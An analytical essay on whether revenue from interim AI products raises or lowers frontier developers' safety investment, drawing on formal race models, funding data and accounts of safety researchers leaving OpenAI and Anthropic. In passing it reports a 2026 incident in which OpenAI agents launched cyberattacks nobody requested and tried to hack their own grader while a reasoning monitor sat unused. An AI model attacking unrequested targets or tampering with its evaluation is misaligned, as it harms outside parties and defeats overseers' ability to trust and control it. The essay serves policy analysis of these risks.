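# How revenue from interim AI products changes safety investment during a frontier development race

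## The question and the basic model of a race

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sell products long before they reach the systems they ultimately want to build. The income from chatbots, coding assistants and paid access to models could fund work that makes AI safer. It could also fund faster development and give each developer a stronger reason to get ahead of the others. A model of a race can help show how these effects balance. In a race, several competitors work towards the same goal, and arriving first is worth more than arriving second. A widely cited early model of an AI race, from 2013, is a useful starting point because it leaves out product revenue, so the effect of adding revenue is easy to see.

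### Interim products and the final prize

An interim product is an AI product that a developer sells before it reaches the advanced system it is aiming for. Interim revenue is the income from such products. The final prize is the gain from reaching the advanced system, especially from reaching it first. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which competitors spend effort or resources to win, uses the related term "intermediate prize" for a payoff for reaching a stage before the end.

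In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator ahead of a public share sale, Anthropic gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". In the meantime, it sells its current Claude models. Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter and still made a net loss, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

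Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another without ever reaching a finish line. In that case there is no final prize, and the companies are competing mostly for the income from being ahead. Most formal models assume a finish line anyway, because it makes the incentives easier to work out.

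### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on lowering the chance that its AI systems cause serious harm. Time counts because a developer that holds back a finished model for more testing loses time on the market, even if the testing itself is cheap. Askell and colleagues note that testing and data collection use up resources, that a cautious developer may lose the advantage of being first, that a safer product may perform less well, and that some profitable products may be too dangerous to build.

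Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, is the easiest of these resources to track. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divided a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and safety research. In Gan's reference case, 45% of compute goes to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. These shares are assumptions, not measurements from any company. Gan also noted that outsiders have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Any figure for a developer's safety investment therefore depends partly on who classified the research and how.

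A second distinction, which matters more for the effect of revenue, is whether safety work fixes faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Companies have commercial reasons to fix these faults. Askell and colleagues argue that customers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or go elsewhere, and that unsafe products also bring lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. The incentive is weaker when customers cannot judge the risk, as is often the case with complex AI systems.

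The incentive to invest in safety is weaker still when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Economists call such harms negative externalities and expect companies to spend too little on preventing them, because the companies bear only part of the cost. Catastrophic-risk work is safety investment aimed at disasters that would mostly harm people outside the company. An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or that helps someone cause mass casualties, would harm everyone else far more than the developer.

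Some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, pleases customers and may also lower the chance of a disaster. But a developer with growing sales could spend more on safety every year and put nearly all of the increase into fixing faults that customers complain about. Total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to how much work goes into reducing catastrophic risk.

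### A race with nothing to sell

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how good it is at building AI. Each chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

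The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

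An example with two teams of known capabilities shows how the race reduces safety. Suppose the stronger team has a capability of 0.9, the weaker has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The weaker team can beat that by setting its safety just under 0.5, and it gains by doing so because losing is worth nothing to it and winning is worth nearly 0.5. The stronger team then lowers its safety to retake the lead, and both keep cutting until the weaker team has no precautions left and a score of 0.6. The stronger team can hold off the weaker one with a safety level of 0.3. It wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

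If enmity is lowered to 0.5, losing to a successful rival is worth half as much as winning. The cuts then stop sooner, when the stronger team's safety is 0.6. To overtake from there, the weaker team would have to drop its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further. The chance of disaster is 40%. Armstrong and colleagues derived the general rule that, when capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals the gap in capability between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is therefore most likely when the top two teams are close in capability and enmity is high.

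They also worked out the average danger when capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. For two teams and a μ of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
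| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

The danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, whereas a team without any such knowledge has to weigh a small improvement in its odds of winning against a certain increase in risk. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

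The percentages deserve little weight because they assume that each added unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit, and nobody knows the real ratio. The mechanism does have some behavioural support, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but also a growing risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They also tended to respond to an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model ruins every team. The experiment shows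 people taking more risks under competitive pressure, as the model requires, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect would be among companies.

### Three ways in which revenue can act

In the 2013 model, teams have no customers and receive no payoff until one of them has built its AI. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot revise it during the race, which is why later economists classify the model as static. Capability comes from a random draw, so a team cannot buy more of it. Adding product revenue changes the model in three ways.

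Revenue from interim products enlarges a developer's budget. A developer that spends 90 units of money on capability research and 10 on safety can spend 180 and 20 if its income doubles. The final system may or may not be safer, because the models also become powerful sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. They can raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives, and the direction of this effect reverses when the market passes a critical size.

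Serving customers also takes up compute that could have gone to research of either kind. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A developer that takes on more customers therefore gains cash for new chips but can use fewer of its existing ones for research.

Revenue also changes what a developer loses in a disaster. A company with no products loses only its chance at the final prize, while a company with a profitable business also loses that business, either because the disaster destroys its market or because governments shut the industry down afterwards. Only future income gives a developer this added reason to be careful, since money it has already earned and spent is gone whether or not a disaster happens.

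Finally, interim revenue changes what a developer gains by being ahead. If customers switch to the best model, each improvement wins sales that would otherwise go to a rival, so a developer has a reason to hurry even if the final prize is far off or may never come.

Interim revenue can raise safety investment by giving a developer more to lose in a disaster, or lower it by making a lead more valuable. Which effect is stronger depends on who gets the revenue. Secure revenue is income that a developer keeps whoever is ahead, but loses in a disaster. Long contracts with customers who are reluctant to switch come close to this. Contested revenue goes to whichever developer is ahead. The 2013 model includes neither, but its two-team example extends easily to both. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used a similar extension to study a pledge by firms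 to give away part of their winnings. They found that such a pledge acts like a reduction in enmity because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

In the case with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 40%. If each developer also has secure revenue worth 0.5, half as much as the final prize, then without a disaster the winner has 1.5 and the loser has 1. The weaker developer now has more to lose by cutting its precautions and proportionately less to gain by winning, so the stronger developer can raise its safety to 0.9 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls to 10%. If the same 0.5 goes only to the winner, winning is still worth 1.5 but losing is worth only 0.5. The stronger developer then has to cut its safety to 0.45 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises to 55%.

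The timing of the revenue also changes the result. Suppose being ahead earns a smaller sum, 0.1. The chance of disaster in the example is 45% if a disaster would wipe out that sum. It rises to 60% if the leading developer collects the money beforehand and keeps it whatever happens, because part of the reward for winning then no longer depends on avoiding a disaster.

Real product income is usually a mixture of the two kinds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this mixture with two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The hazard is the rate per month or year at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. It is zero while safety keeps up with the more advanced firm and tends to rise as that firm pulls further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently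 ends both firms' profits. A firm that speeds up takes sales from its rival but also puts its own future sales at risk, so the income gives it a reason to race and a reason to hold back.

People who disagree about interim revenue tend to emphasise different parts of this mechanism. Some argue that revenue funds safety, because a developer without income cannot afford the researchers and compute that serious safety work needs. Others argue that it intensifies the race, because developers spend it on capability research and compete harder for the customers who supply it. A third group argues that it makes developers more careful about any step that could destroy their business, because they have more to lose.

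## The case that product revenue pays for safety work

The argument that revenue helps safety has four steps. Useful safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones that exist. Frontier models cost more than donors will give. Sales cover the shortfall, partly by attracting more investment. A developer that leads the market can then push its rivals and governments towards higher standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of this argument to explain why organisations that began with a mission to make AI safe and beneficial now sell products. They also argue that developers learn about dangers by selling early products while the stakes are still low.

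### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for studying the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate before a human judge, don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models.

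Anthropic adds that safety researchers need to develop such models themselves. Customers can send a model questions, but they can't retrain it freely or examine its internal workings. This argument is weaker, because a developer could give outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive has since committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access like that of employees (Amodei, 2026). Outsiders would still need the developer's permission, though, and they couldn't decide what it builds next.

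*Core views* doesn't mention sales as the source of the money, but Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, does. It calls commercial success "central to our mission", partly because that success supports research on frontier models.

### What donors give and what developers spend

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon found donations too small. By its own account, it raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while its founders came to believe they needed billions of dollars a year. In 2019 they estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that year that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more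 capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which raises $4.6 billion a year.

OpenAI created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that this would let it raise investment and offer staff shares in its success. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. At the time, OpenAI intended to work on "new AI technologies, not commercial products". Four months later, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its early technologies instead. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune (2019) that licensing was meant to fund work on AGI and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that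 conflicted with its mission.

In June 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive a reply. OpenAI (2020) said in the announcement that sales would help "pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". Its plan to avoid commercial products had lasted fifteen months. This supports the claim that frontier research is hard to fund without customers, but it also suggests that a developer may not keep its limits on commercial work when it needs money.

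Donors now give far more than they did then. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists thirteen funders of AI safety work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The table compares the combined donations with two developers' spending. Developers rarely publish the cost of training a single model, so the closest available figures are for all research and development, or for all costs. The Anthropic figure comes from the trade magazine R&D World, and the OpenAI figure comes from leaked accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

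| Money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Donations to AI safety, 2025 | About $0.57 billion |
| Donations to AI safety, expected for 2026 | About $1.85 billion |
| Anthropic's research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.74 billion |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion |

The donation totals are rough. The list counts some money twice because some funders give through others, and notes in the *AI safety funder bulletin* show that several of the 2026 figures are projections from announced plans or from grants made so far. This imprecision matters little, because at its first-half rate Anthropic alone would spend about $19.5 billion on research and development in 2026, more than ten times what all thirteen funders expect to give. Donors can pay for a lot of research on existing models, but they couldn't keep a developer at the frontier.

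Even a small share of such a budget would be large by the standards of charity. Suppose Anthropic split its research money ten to one between capability and safety research, as Gan's reference case splits research compute. Safety would receive about $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the donors' combined total, and supporters of the argument emphasise this figure. Critics emphasise the $17.7 billion that would go to capability research.

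Frontier developers fund themselves with outside capital as well as sales. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion covered well under half its costs, and outside capital covered the rest. Anthropic comes closer to supporting itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Even so, Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, expects frontier developers to keep needing outside capital because of the upfront cost of training.

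Strong sales make that capital easier to raise, and Anthropic has named safety among its uses. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $3.5 billion investment and promised deeper research in alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (studying how models work internally). That September, Anthropic (2025) said that a $13 billion investment would "deepen our safety research". In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of $65 billion, and cited annualised sales of more than $47 billion. The company also mentioned computing capacity or growing customer demand in each announcement, and specified no amount for safety in any of them. The announcements are evidence of what Anthropic wanted investors and the public to expect, but they don't show how it divided the money.

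Commercial success can also pay for safety work outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds much of its wealth as a stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 by Manifund's count, but is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

### How a leading developer could raise its rivals' standards

Anthropic's founders also hoped to influence the models that other companies build. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. Its published risk analyses can also help governments and the public oversee the industry.

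Amodei's most specific example is about hiring. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way.

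In a better-documented case, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his account, though the White House may have had other reasons. Anthropic had also called for governments to require such access, so its lobbying may have influenced the accord as much as its example did.

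In this argument, revenue matters because it helps a company stay ahead. Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can pull others up more strongly. He also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The best evidence that Anthropic takes this effect seriously dates from 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up a possible lead by waiting, but it had no product business to protect at the time.

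### Learning from products while the stakes are low

Products can also show developers how their systems fail. OpenAI released its API in 2020 to a limited group of approved users. Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. The company could also cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam or disinformation, which it could not have done if it had published the model itself. OpenAI expected problems in real use to guide the release of future systems. On this view, a developer that releases a series of modest systems can manage the failures as they arise, whereas one that kept everything private until it reached AGI would meet many of them at once.

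This case holds only if lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. *Core views* itself warns that some problems may appear only once models understand their own situation well enough to deceive people. A long record of safe products would then be weak evidence that the next model is safe.

Developers also need time to act on what they learn. Amodei describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, yet he wants to slow development because safety work is struggling to keep up. His main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei fears a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

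The incident is a good example of a warning that did little harm, but a weak argument for selling products. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance, which suggests that the failure arose in testing rather than customer use. Large numbers of customers are still useful for finding rare faults and unexpected misuse. For other failures, internal testing or a small trial like OpenAI's may reveal nearly as much as a mass-market product, with less pressure to expand.

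### What has to be true for the argument to work

Product revenue pays for safety work only if the developer chooses to spend some of it that way, and selling products does not ensure that it will. Anthropic tries to address this through its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to its share-sale filing, a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. OpenAI's structure in 2019 had a similar aim, and its investors and employees signed agreements that put its mission ahead of their returns. Amodei also says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks.

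These safeguards make safety spending more likely but don't set a minimum. A duty to balance several interests lets the company choose the amount, and "substantial" could mean 5% or 40%. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write such filings to attract investors, so the tone may not reflect what Anthropic does. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is more critical, arguing that Anthropic kept a binding safety commitment while its valuation grew from $4 billion to $183 billion, then dropped it at $380 billion. The timing alone doesn't show that money was the reason. Actual spending figures would be better evidence than the promises or the criticism.

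The argument also requires that the developer doesn't speed up its rivals so much that the harm outweighs its safety work. Anthropic replies in *Claude's Constitution* that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. But even if powerful AI is certain to come, another well-funded competitor could bring it sooner. The researcher Andy Matuschak objected that *Core views* doesn't discuss the strong incentives to accelerate that Anthropic and its staff would face, or explain how the company's actions would affect other developers. Amodei's later account of the race to the top partly answers the second objection. On incentives, he replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

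That restraint may be harder to maintain now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the race whose commercial pressures Amodei warns about. Developers may also have an alternative to selling products. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has raised its money from investors without selling anything first.

Finally, some of the money has to fund work on catastrophic risk. *Core views* separates research that makes models more helpful, honest and reliable from research that tests whether they are really safe. The first kind often improves products. When Anthropic announced its September 2025 investment, it credited its growth partly to its focus on safety, including alignment and interpretability research that makes its models more reliable. Customers have less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developer.

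Anthropic replies that commercially useful research also helps with the harder problems. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made chatbots more useful, and Anthropic says its later methods for automatically finding and correcting harmful behaviour would have been impossible without it. This is a good reason to count some product work as safety investment, but not all safety research helps products. Anthropic says that if making advanced AI safe turns out to be nearly impossible, the most important research will be work that builds a strong case for halting development. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Stopping would end its plans for more powerful products, so the more Anthropic earns from each new generation of models, the more revenue it would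 give up by keeping that promise.

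## The case that product revenue speeds the race

A developer that would lose billions of dollars by stopping also has a reason not to slow down. People who think revenue makes the race worse argue that sales justify bigger research budgets, create deadlines that cut testing short, and show investors and rivals how much money they could make. Two economists have formally modeled the budget argument. The other arguments come mainly from people who have worked at the companies, and several of those people blame rivalry in general more than revenue.

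### A contest with a lesser prize

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears the cost of its effort and only the winners collect anything. Two teams each choose how much to invest in research. If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the team's chance of winning is:

*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

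Here *a* is the team's best possible chance of winning with its technology and knowledge, and *b* is the difficulty of the research. Because of *b*, a team can fail even without a rival. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and each unit of investment costs *c*.

Each team maximizes its chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even, so it keeps investing until its expected winnings just cover its costs. This happens when the two teams' combined investment reaches *a*/*c* − *b*, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. A team takes part only if its coefficient is higher than the amount its rival invests. The team with the highest coefficient invests up to that coefficient, so a team with a lower one would lose money by joining and stays out. Two teams race only if their coefficients are equal. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious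 competitors would stay small, perhaps half a dozen, and they welcomed this because more teams had meant more danger in the 2013 model.

They then added an intermediate prize, which stands for an advanced system that has commercial value but falls short of AGI. The prize is worth α, between 0 and 1, and a team that misses AGI can still win it. The chance of winning only this prize depends on investment in the same way as before, with *d* as its maximum. The only change to the calculation is that *a* + α*d* replaces *a* in the coefficient, so a team can invest more before it starts to lose money.

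Suppose a team without a serious rival has a best possible chance of 25%, a difficulty of 1 and a cost of 0.1 per unit. The intermediate prize is worth half as much as AGI, and the best possible chance of winning it is 50%.

| | AGI is the only prize | With the intermediate prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units invested | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cost, as a share of AGI's value | 15% | 40% |
| Chance of building AGI | 15% | 20% |
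| Chance of winning only the intermediate prize | None | 40% |

The team spends more than twice as much, and its chance of building AGI rises by a third, to 20%. That figure follows from the definitions earlier in Naudé and Dimitri's paper. Their formula would give 40%, which can't be right because the team's best possible chance is 25%. The formula counts the value of the intermediate prize as if it were an extra chance of building AGI. Correcting this makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the team aims for the highest profit instead of the highest chance of winning, it invests less, but the intermediate prize still raises its chance of building AGI from about 9% to 14%.

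Naudé and Dimitri concluded that an intermediate prize makes public control of AI more urgent, because it makes a possibly dangerous system more likely to be built. In the example, the chance that a finished AGI is unsafe would have to fall by a quarter just to keep the overall risk the same. The argument that revenue pays for safety holds only if that revenue lowers the chance by at least that much.

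The equations also imply that revenue can change who takes part in the race. If the research is so difficult that nobody would race for AGI alone, a large enough intermediate prize can start a race. A company with excellent products but mediocre research could crowd out a better research team, which might make AGI less likely.

The model does not include time, so it shows AGI becoming more likely but not arriving sooner. Developers in the model also receive the lesser prize only if they fail to reach AGI, whereas real developers earn money during the race and can spend it on the next model.

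### Whether "quality" includes safety

In the 2018 working paper, Naudé and Dimitri also wrote that the intermediate prize would raise the quality of research and, through higher investment, the quality of the eventual AGI. They repeated the claim in a column for general readers, *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*. In the 2020 journal version, they kept the finding that AGI becomes more likely but dropped the claim about quality from their main results.

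They were right to drop it, because each team in the model chooses only how much to invest. The model has no equivalent of the 2013 model's safety level, so "quality" can only mean that better-funded research is more likely to succeed. The equations would be the same even if a team spent every extra dollar on capability research.

The word "quality" is misleading because Naudé and Dimitri use it elsewhere to refer to safety. They describe a "poor-quality AGI" as one that ignores human welfare because its developers cut corners, and they suggest that extra investment could go towards "a quality, friendly, AGI". They give no argument that better-funded research leads to a safer system.

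Their policy advice has a similar problem. They recommend that governments offer intermediate prizes of their own, even though they warn that such prizes make public control more urgent. The advice makes more sense together with their proposal for public procurement, in which a government buys advanced systems and requires developers to build in certain constraints. Ordinary customers rarely attach safety conditions to their purchases.

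### Launch dates and safety testing

People inside the companies describe pressures that the model leaves out, including the launch date. Much safety testing has to wait until an AI model is nearly finished, so if development overruns and the launch date stays fixed, the testing gets shorter. techyes' *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* recounts a Washington Post report in which an anonymous source said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests and planned the launch party before it knew whether the product was safe.

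One anonymous account is weak evidence, but David Robinson later described a similar pressure under his own name. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI and resigned in October 2026. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

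Robinson also disputed the argument that developers learn about safety by releasing products, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He called it trial and error, and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). This is a serious objection to the case for selling early products while the stakes are low, because the stakes rise with each new model. Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plant operators, who can't wait for an accident to learn what to fix.

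OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it has sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions a model release that the company delayed over safety concerns. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused training stronger models after its agents attacked outside targets, and it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, pending new safety measures. But the training pause followed a serious incident, while Robinson was complaining about the pace of ordinary launches.

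The same incident is also a reason not to blame every failure on commercial pressure. OpenAI had a tool that could have raised the alarm by monitoring its models' written reasoning. It admitted that it hadn't switched the tool on because it had underestimated the models' abilities, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story. A wealthier or less hurried company could have made the same mistake.

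### Competition for staff and compute

Product teams and safety teams also compete for the same people and chips. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then dissolved his team and moved its work into other research groups.

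That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Over the same period, the company hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. The figures fit Leike's complaint, but Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", not managers moving them to product work. He was also a critic of the company. Gizmodo lists further departures and closures up to 2026, including the end of the Mission Alignment team that February. The list shows instability in OpenAI's safety work, but not how much money or compute that work lost.

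There is better evidence that one developer's sales change what its rivals do. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, took an early lead among software developers and businesses. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI responded by moving staff and compute to its own coding product, Codex, and cutting back its video generator, its web browser and a partnership with Disney. Altman admitted that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be, both in products and in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

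OpenAI's response is what we would expect when customers move to whichever developer is ahead. It doesn't show that safety research lost resources, because the resources OpenAI is known to have moved came from other products.

Revenue can also influence what kind of AI developers build. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", according to Fortune (2026). He would prefer a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. If he is right that agents are harder to control, the money in selling them could increase the danger even if it didn't speed up progress.

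### Whether the critics blame revenue or rivalry

The researchers who left AI companies in 2026 did not all make the same complaint, though news coverage often groups them together. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He did not mention sales, customers or products in his statement, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. That motive could exist at a company with no product revenue.

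Joe Benton (2026) also blamed competition in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, written shortly after he left. He argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Lost sales could be part of that cost, but he didn't mention them.

Leike and Robinson offer stronger evidence for the case against revenue because they complained about products and launches. But a company may also rush a model out to attract researchers and investors, or to avoid looking slower than its rivals, even if the model earns little.

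Bengio (2026) draws the clearest distinction between profit incentives and the race. In an open letter published in October 2026, he urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He listed shareholders, profit incentives and the race itself as separate constraints on the companies' chief executives. He added that safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. However, he spent the most time rejecting arguments about rivalry: that the United States must beat China, and that each American company must beat the others because only it can be trusted.

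His organisation, LawZero, avoids shareholders and product sales. It began in 2025 with $30 million from donors, and Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026. Anthropic spends about that much on research and development in four days.

People who resign in protest are not typical of the staff. Those who think their company handles the pressure well tend to stay, and they have less reason to write about it. This caution is more useful than questioning the motives of those who resign, as critics sometimes do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported comments that staff discover their conscience only after they have made enough money, and that they should disclose their shareholdings. Coxon is a poor target for this criticism because he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

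### Whether the race would run without sales

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led its safety team with Leike, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with two others. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It says this lets its staff avoid the distraction of management and product cycles, and shields safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". By 2026 it had released no product.

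The company is still in the race, though. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It also faces competition from companies with other sources of income. Meta tried to buy it and failed, and one of its founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in July 2025, according to i-SCOOP. It is also unclear how the company will repay its investors if superintelligence takes a long time, a question Hetzner (2024) raised when the company launched. A promise to sell nothing will be harder to keep if the money runs short.

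The best reply to the case against revenue is that investors or governments would pay for the race even if developers sold nothing, and Safe Superintelligence supports this. Outside capital already pays for most of OpenAI's costs. Governments have also funded races that had no customers, as with nuclear weapons. Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place those weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the race first.

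This is a good argument that a race would happen without sales, but a weaker argument that the race would be as large. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team never runs short of money, because it can pay for any project that is expected to break even. The intermediate prize still raises spending, because a project with two ways to pay off can justify a larger budget. In the earlier example, the race continues without the prize, but spending falls from 40% of AGI's value to 15%.

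The reply becomes stronger if AGI is worth far more than any product sold along the way. If AGI were worth ten times as much in the example and the intermediate prize stayed the same size, the team would invest so heavily in AGI that the intermediate prize would raise its chance of success only from 24% to 24.1%. A government seeking a military advantage might behave like this, since it doesn't need to break even. Private investors seem to care more about sales. Anthropic advertises its growing revenue when it announces new investment, which suggests that the promise of AGI isn't enough for them.

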